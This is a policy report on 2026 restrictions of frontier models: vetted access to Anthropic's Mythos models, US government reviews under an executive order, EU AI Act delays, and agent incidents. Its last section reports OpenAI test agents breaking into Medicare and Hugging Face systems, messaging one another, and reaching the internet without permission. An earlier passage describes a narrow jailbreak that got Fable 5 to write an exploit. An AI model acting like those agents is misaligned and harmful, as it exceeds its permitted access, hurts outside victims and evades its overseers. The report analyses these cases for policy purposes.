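Each new partner makes misuse more likely, since an employee could abuse the model or a criminal could steal an account. As with the Meltdown embargo, small risks add up. If each organisation has a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The damage would usually be smaller than if the weights leaked, because Anthropic can close an account. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes a later model, says the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers are exempt.

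A thief could also target the findings, because Anthropic and the outside firms hold details of thousands of unrepaired flaws. For each one, Anthropic publishes only a hash, a code computed from the details, which it can later use to prove that it knew of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but the private records still need protection.

Even a perfect vetting system works only until someone else releases a similar model. On 2 June Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. CEPA, a think tank, argues that restrictions will at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind, and it recommends open models that defenders can run themselves.

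OpenAI has already come close to matching Anthropic's model. On a test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because each company used its own set of tasks. Axios reports that OpenAI also vets users before giving them its strongest security tools. As long as both companies do this, defenders keep their head start, but a third developer could end it by publishing the weights of a similarly capable model.

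Landolt and colleagues would answer CEPA that a head start only needs to be a delay long enough for defenders to finish their repairs. This is a good reply for Firefox, but a much weaker one for the 4,458 open-source reports without a known patch.

### The developer as gatekeeper

Anthropic decided which companies to protect first. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model while some of their competitors couldn't, and the only bank among the launch partners was the largest in the United States. Giving access first to the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people is defensible, but it favours large companies, which already have the best security teams.

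If the strongest models are too dangerous to give to everyone, however, somebody has to choose who gets them. CEPA quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger as saying that the first steps of attacking and defending a network "look exactly the same". A filter based only on the content of a request will therefore either block defenders, as Fable 5 sometimes did, or let attackers through. Checking who is making the request avoids part of this problem.

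IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests matching restrictions to risk. Developers would promote low-risk tools openly, control access to riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few selected defenders, giving defenders priority at every level. Anthropic's three access levels, introduced in October, follow a similar idea and let security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation. But Anthropic still sets the conditions and judges the applications, whereas the neutral board proposed in 2021 for staged releases would take that decision away from the developer.

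Since the summer, Anthropic has shared some of the choice of who gets access with US government partners. SecurityWeek reports that it has been expanding Glasswing with them, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

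## GPT-5.6 and Fable 5: the US government enters the release schedule

In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government had halted one public release three days after it began and had a say in choosing the first customers for another. The government did both before finishing its rules for reviewing models, and it has kept the finished rules secret.

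### The order of 2 June

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to prepare a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed a certain threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a toxin would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking.

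A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The text sets no limit on how long these partners can have the model before the public does, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A hospital that expected the public release 30 days after a review began could be too early or too late by weeks.

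The government's access window lasts at most 30 days. It isn't a waiting period, because a review could end after two days. The order also creates no checkpoint, because it doesn't make release depend on what the testers find. Section 3 authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the White House in May rejected an earlier draft that allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Even a 30-day review would use up three-fifths of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays in the lead. A developer loses less if the review runs while the developer is still finishing the model, but the version the government tests may then differ from the one the public gets.

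The order is also meant to speed up repairs. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches, which is where work piled up after Project Glasswing. It also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

### Two interventions in one month

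Officials had 60 days to write the framework, but two frontier models were ready for release before then.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | |
| 12 June | The government restricts both, and Anthropic disables them for everyone | |
| 26 June | The government lets about 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 | About 20 approved organisations get access |
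| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases it to the public |

### Fable 5: three days of access, 19 days without

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

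Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and for one flaw it also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The directive didn't specify the security concern.

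Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all eight could do it. If so, the suspension took away nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

Officials still had some reason to act before they knew this. Only the safeguards keep a Fable 5 user from the abilities of Mythos 5, so a small gap in them might have led to a larger one. Pausing to find out can be justified if the answer comes quickly. But Anthropic had already compared the reported abilities with GPT-5.5's on 12 June, and the restrictions lasted until 30 June. What officials did in those 18 days isn't public, and the test results come from Anthropic, which wanted the restrictions lifted.

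The one known safety gain is a fix for the Amazon technique. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, which then go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

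The directive was harder to justify for Mythos 5. Only vetted defenders could use that model, and it already had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards changed little about Mythos 5's risks. Some US organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks while they were using it to look for flaws, and foreign partners were still waiting for access as of 30 June.

The episode also showed that there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. It might score high on the third,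 because Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The scale will therefore need a rule for combining the scores, and Anthropic's first outline doesn't give one.

Alongside a settlement, and perhaps in return for it, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for their research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

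Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a hospital that had kept its old setup could go back to it. Hospitals outside the United States faced a greater risk because the directive targeted foreign users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks could have kept the models running at least for Americans.

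### GPT-5.6: about 20 approved customers

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Officials reportedly believed that delaying the wider release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

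*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access on 26 June. OpenAI didn't name them, and accounts of who chose them differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, and TechSpot describes case-by-case approval. By the last two accounts, the government could veto any customer. It hasn't published the criteria it used.

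CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Any faults the testers found in that time have not become public.

The preview mainly gave CAISI time to test. It could reveal little through use. Suppose each of the 20 organisations let 1,000 people use the model. If no harm appeared among those 20,000 users, the harm rate could still be as high as 1.5 in 10,000 by the rule of three, even leaving aside slow harms and criminal misuse. Thirteen days is also a short head start for defenders. Landolt and colleagues' estimates imply that a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to find a flaw and release a patch.

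OpenAI complied but called the step temporary, said it didn't want government-controlled access to become the norm, and pointed out that the standards the executive order had called for didn't exist yet. The last point is strong, because a company can't show that it meets a standard nobody has written. The objection to the government choosing customers is weaker, because a developer that chooses them has its own commercial interests. Published criteria would help whoever makes the choice.

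### How voluntary the review is

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers cooperated because they expected resistance to cost more. The dates of June give a rough way to test this. OpenAI's cooperation cost it 13 days, and the suspension cost Anthropic 19. A developer that cares only about days on the market should cooperate if doing so lowers its risk of suspension by more than

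$$\frac{13}{19}\approx 68$$

percentage points, which is a great deal. But a suspension without notice breaks customers' products and damages trust. If a day of suspension is five times as costly as a day of delay before launch, the figure falls to about 14 points.

Cooperation may not lower the risk even by that much. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the government restricted the model anyway. But developers may have other reasons to agree to the review. TechTarget (2026) doubts that it will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts.

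Whether a developer cooperates also depends on what its rivals do, as in the race to be first. If all the leading developers accept similar reviews, none loses its place, although a developer whose model falls just below the review threshold still gains a month on the others.

### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete by its deadline, but wouldn't say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under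 wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part will see the details.

The order classifies the test, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. The order doesn't classify the framework, but the official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some details of the framework have leaked. It covers only the most capable models from US developers, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion article that relays Axios' reporting, adds that open-source models are exempt and that a developer's own employees can make only limited use of a model during its 30-day review. If this is accurate, the developer loses a month of sales, and its engineers and researchers lose much of the use of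 their best tool during that time.

By September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that officials let big companies read the rules but largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large developers can plan for the review from the start, while a small developer may not learn what the government expects until its model is nearly finished.

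The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a "de facto" licensing system. The events of June partly support that description, since the government stopped one product and approved the customers of another, and neither company felt able to refuse. But an ordinary licence also protects the applicant. A drugmaker knows what it has to prove, and the FDA must give reasons if it refuses approval. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks it has been treated unfairly can't rely on the order in court. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

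CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials have since announced deadlines for auditors and internal controls under the White House Accord, a separate scheme.

### What secrecy does to other people's plans

Lawyers can give developers only general advice. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider leaving room in their schedules for a review of up to 30 days. A developer in the framework can ask whether its model is covered, but it can't tell its customers how long the partner stage will last unless the government has told it privately.

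Deployers know less. Take the hospital that wants to shut off remote logins just before the release of a model that is good at hacking. Suppose that it knows only that the release will come within 60 days, with every day equally likely. Each day it shuts the logins too early costs 1 in lost appointments, and each day it leaves them open after the release costs 5 in expected damage. If the hospital acts on day $x$, its expected cost is

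$$\frac{(60-x)^2+5x^2}{120}.$$

This is lowest on day 10, at 25. The hospital loses appointments unnecessarily for about 21 days on average, and there is still a one-in-six chance that the release comes first. If the hospital knew the release date to within two weeks, the figure would fall to about 6. The government could provide that information by announcing only that a review had begun and when the next stage would start, without revealing anything about its test.

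Secrecy also makes the test results hard to use. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that deployers need an independent check on a developer's safety claims, partly so they can later tell whether a failure came from the model or from how they installed it. If the hospital's new assistant opens a harmful file, it would help to know whether the government tested for that, but at present the hospital may not even know whether the government tested the model.

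The government could publish a threshold and still keep the test secret. De Mooy gives the example of export controls, for which the government has long published measures such as encryption key length or processor speed while keeping its own assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore see whether the rules applied to them. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also contrasts the classified threshold with the European Union's public criteria. Hacking ability is harder to express in a single number than key length, and developers could train a model to score just below a public limit. A rough public screen, with a classified test for models that pass it, would avoid most of that problem.

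### The testers

CAISI, which the Commerce Department called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, did the practical work in both June cases. In May 2026 the centre's work was expanding, with new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order then gave the NSA the decision about which models count as covered and left the Commerce Department in a consulting role.

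That month, administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report for this and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. With those reports paused, the public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic repeated it, and a developer has little reason to repeat an unfavourable opinion.

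The US government also asked developers to withhold unreleased models from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, but reversed the request in October. Axios had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. A second tester is useful even if it is no better than the first. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness, the chance that both miss it is 9% if they work independently, and higher if they share methods. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and with CAISI's reports on hold, it was one of the few other official bodies that could have given outsiders any information.

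### Published evidence, or no gate at all

The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards for evaluating models, while government agencies keep the final decision. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

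These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and suitable staff. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. An extra assessor would also take up some of the 30 days. For the hospital, the published criteria might be the more useful half of the proposal, because it could use them to check whether it qualifies for early access. A rejected applicant could cite them when contesting the decision.

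Semafor's article partly defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe and that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, for attack as well as defence. A government would understandably keep that private. But if this is the purpose, customers shouldn't treat a completed review as a sign of safety. There is also a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants to use a flaw against a foreign target has a reason not to tell the people who could fix it.

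Other critics want no gate at all. A Blaze Media article accepts that a 30-day review gives institutions time to protect themselves, but warns that China could use that month to steal American technology or overtake it. The worry about theft has some merit, since each extra place that holds a model is another target. The worry about being overtaken is less convincing, because a developer can train its next model while a release is delayed, unless the reported limits on staff use turn out to be strict. The comparison between GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 also suggested a gap of about six months, so a month's delay would use up about a sixth of it.

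If the leaks are accurate, the framework exempts foreign and open-source models from review, so its protection lasts only until one of them matches the reviewed models.

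## The EU AI Act: fixed dates and standards that were not ready

The European Union's AI Act gave developers and deployers two to three years' notice of their main duties, whereas the US government kept its framework for reviewing models secret. But a published date helps only if everyone can be ready by then. The strictest duties depended on unfinished technical standards, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties nine days before the first were due to apply.

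### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years.

| Original date | What was to begin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | Began on time |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Began on time |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | Began on time |
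| 2 August 2026 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The order roughly follows how much preparation each duty needs. A company can obey a ban by not selling the banned product. The developer of a general-purpose model, a versatile model that many tools can use, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

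The rules for high-risk systems take effect last. The National Law Review lists stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must meet detailed requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping.

### How one late step delays the rest

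Suppose a hospital wants to use new AI software that reads X-rays, and the software needs an outside assessment because it is part of a medical device. The developer first needs technical standards, which turn a general requirement such as accuracy into specific procedures. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission, the EU's executive, then checks each standard against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it passes. From then on, authorities presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. A developer can also show compliance in other ways, but without that presumption.

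An assessment body then examines the software. Only bodies designated under the Act can do this, so each country must first have an authority to designate them. Finally, the hospital needs the developer's documents, because its staff can't supervise the software properly without knowing its limits.

Suppose the Commission takes three months to check a standard, the developer nine to apply it, the assessment body six to examine the software, and the hospital three to prepare. If the standard comes out in month $S$ and the assessment body is ready in month $A$, the hospital can start in month

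$$\max(S+12,\,A)+9.$$

| Standard published | Assessment body ready | Hospital can start |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 10 | Month 21 |
| Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 27 |
| Month 0 | Month 18 | Month 27 |
| Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 27 |

In the last row, speeding up only the standard or only the assessment body saves no time. Given the 21 months in the first row, the last standard needed to come out by early November 2025 to meet the original product date of 2 August 2027.

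### Why the standards were late

By November 2025, CEN and CENELEC hadn't published any of the standards, although they had set up their joint committee on AI in 2021. In a newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the tight timetable, limited resources and the complexity of the task. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, so consensus took time. Existing international work didn't cover everything in the Act either.

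In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if the consultation went well, with the committee addressing any comments in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Developers could plausibly build their procedures around the first version of a standard, then have to revise them when the second version corrects it.

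Even under the faster schedule, the target was the last quarter of 2026, after the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply. The standard on quality management was among the first to be ready. CEN and CENELEC were about to start consulting on it in October 2025, and it came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

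### A conditional date or a fixed one

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), citing the missing standards and guidance and the late designation of national authorities and assessment bodies. The high-risk rules would begin only after the Commission had decided that enough support was available. According to the full text in the register of the Council of the EU, the rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after that decision and to products 12 months after it. The latest start dates would be 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, even if the standards were not ready.

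The proposal was therefore a checkpoint with a time limit. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, preferred fixed dates and chose the final dates the Commission had proposed. The table compares the two designs for stand-alone systems.

| Commission decides that support is ready | Start under the proposal | Start under the fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
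| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 2 June 2027 or later, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

Under the Commission's design, the rules could have begun earlier than the fixed date, but not later. If the standards arrived at the end of 2026 and the Commission approved them three months later, the rules would have begun at the end of September 2027. In that case, the fixed date delays people's protection by about two months.

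The Commission's design avoided making companies comply before they had the tools, without making the public wait longer than necessary. But companies would have had trouble predicting the date. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the trigger was a Commission decision that support was adequate, so available standards alone wouldn't have been enough. Companies would then have had six months' notice, less than the nine months the developer in the example needs to apply a standard.

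A parliamentary committee argued that fixed dates would provide predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The Council's presidency also promised greater legal certainty, in a statement reproduced in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. Fixed dates also avoid an incentive that a conditional date would have created. Industry representatives help write the standards, and any who wanted the rules to begin later would have had a reason to slow the drafting.

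The negotiations created uncertainty for eight months. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over the list of regulated products held it up, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached one on 7 May, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* had warned that if they missed 2 August, the old date would apply, probably before the standards and guidance existed.

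### The amending law

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moves the two dates and, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also moves most requirements for AI in machinery into the separate law on machinery.

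The new timetable still leaves little room for delay. In the hospital example, if a standard is published at the end of 2026, the hospital could start at the end of September 2028, two months after the new product date. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone rules begin, to publish guidance on how developers should monitor systems after sale.

Assessment bodies that already check products such as medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them for 18 months without a separate designation under the Act. That period ends on 27 January 2028, six months before the product rules begin. Unless enough of these bodies are designated by then, developers may struggle to find an assessor when demand is highest.

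The amending law calls for the Commission to have the support ready in time, but the new dates apply even if it isn't. If the standards are late again, either companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to pass another delay.

### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models began on time because they depended less on other people's work. The Commission's AI Office enforces them directly, and no outside body has to assess a model before release. Developers could follow a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts instead of waiting for standards. It came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab 48. The code doesn't give the same presumption of conformity as a standard, but developers can use it to show how they comply.

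For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't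 published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

A year after the duty to publish a summary began, more than 30 companies still hadn't published one. Some may have had a valid reason, since the Act gives developers extra time for models released before August 2025. But the case suggests that a duty without penalties may achieve little among companies that don't comply voluntarily. The first requests came almost 13 months after the duties began, long enough for about eight leading models to be released at the median pace.

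On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would make it less dependent on what developers choose to report.

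In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and hadn't named the companies. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received requests about safety and security. Mondaq gives that number for the requests about training data, so Arab 48 may have confused the two sets of requests.

### What the delay cost

The Commission estimated that its whole package of changes would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. It prepared no impact assessment, arguing that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, but Parliament and the Council then spent months choosing between two options.

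The estimate of savings leaves out what companies lost by preparing for August 2026. Many now have to revise their compliance plans, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Much of their work will remain useful because the main requirements haven't changed, but they paid for it earlier than necessary.

Suppose that preparing without a standard costs a company 100, and preparing later with one costs 60. If the company waits and the date doesn't move, a last-minute rush costs 180. When the chance of a postponement is $\pi$, waiting costs less on average if

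$$60\pi+180(1-\pi)<100,$$

that is, if $\pi$ is above two-thirds. In this example, a company that prepared on time paid 40 more than a rival that bet on the delay. Having seen that bet pay off, more companies may make it before December 2027, and then ask for another delay because they aren't ready.

For the public, the delay can last much longer than 16 months. Under the amending law, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A hiring program first sold to private employers in 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but now it may never have to.

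If developers launch 100 such systems a month, the delay adds 1,600 exempt ones. If a third of those still exempt lose that status each year through a significant redesign, about 700 will remain exempt two years after the rules begin. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major improvements afterwards. The delay also gives employers and banks longer to build their work around these systems, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

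The public lost less than these figures suggest, because rules without standards or working authorities would have protected people poorly in August 2026, and data protection law still applies. But the EU also postponed some duties that hardly depend on standards. One requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. An employer can tell applicants that software ranks them without a technical standard, but it needs to know whether the software counts as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on that were still drafts in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If the Commission had finished them first, this duty could have begun well before December 2027.

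## The agent incidents of 2026: harm before release and late reports

The EU's high-risk duties and the American reviews both take effect around the time a developer offers a product to others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models did harm before that point, while the company was still training and testing them. The models were working as agents, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. In June, one agent got into non-public files at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, other agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered the first breach only because it was investigating the second.

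### How long the news took

| Date in 2026 | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI learns that its models did it | By 12 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September | 20 July |
| The public hears of the breach | 23 September, from the prime minister | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, gives the date by which OpenAI had logged the breach. OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach for about the first 55 days, and for the other 29 it knew but was still investigating.

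The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details 12 days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The Hugging Face case moved faster because the victim caught the intruders itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face published a notice and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,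 says this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The next day, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

Other developers also disclosed incidents late. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached real organisations' systems during tests going back to April, and in September Google confirmed an incident from May. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

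OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Hugging Face had done so, publishing a short notice on 16 July, a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and a correction on 30 July about which outside parties had taken part (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The correction shows that an early account can implicate the wrong people. A private notice to the victim carries much less of that risk, and it would have given Services Australia 29 more days to secure its portal.

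On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, together with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", where it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Developers can have good reasons to delay publication, as with software flaws. But in coordinated disclosure the vendor hears about a flaw at the start, and a developer could tell the victim of a breach just as early.

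### Warnings inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the first signs appeared in May. By the 26th, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a shared internal service. It took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

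Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the warning signs 46 days before agents got into Hugging Face, but the leaders in charge of incidents didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating.

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the test would have continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it.

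This rule will interrupt a lot of harmless work, but that can be worthwhile. If a breach would do 100 times as much harm as stopping a run, staff should stop the run whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

### Why a checkpoint at release would have come too late

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check at public release would not have applied to it. A developer could ask the US government to review such a model under Executive Order 14409, but would have little reason to.

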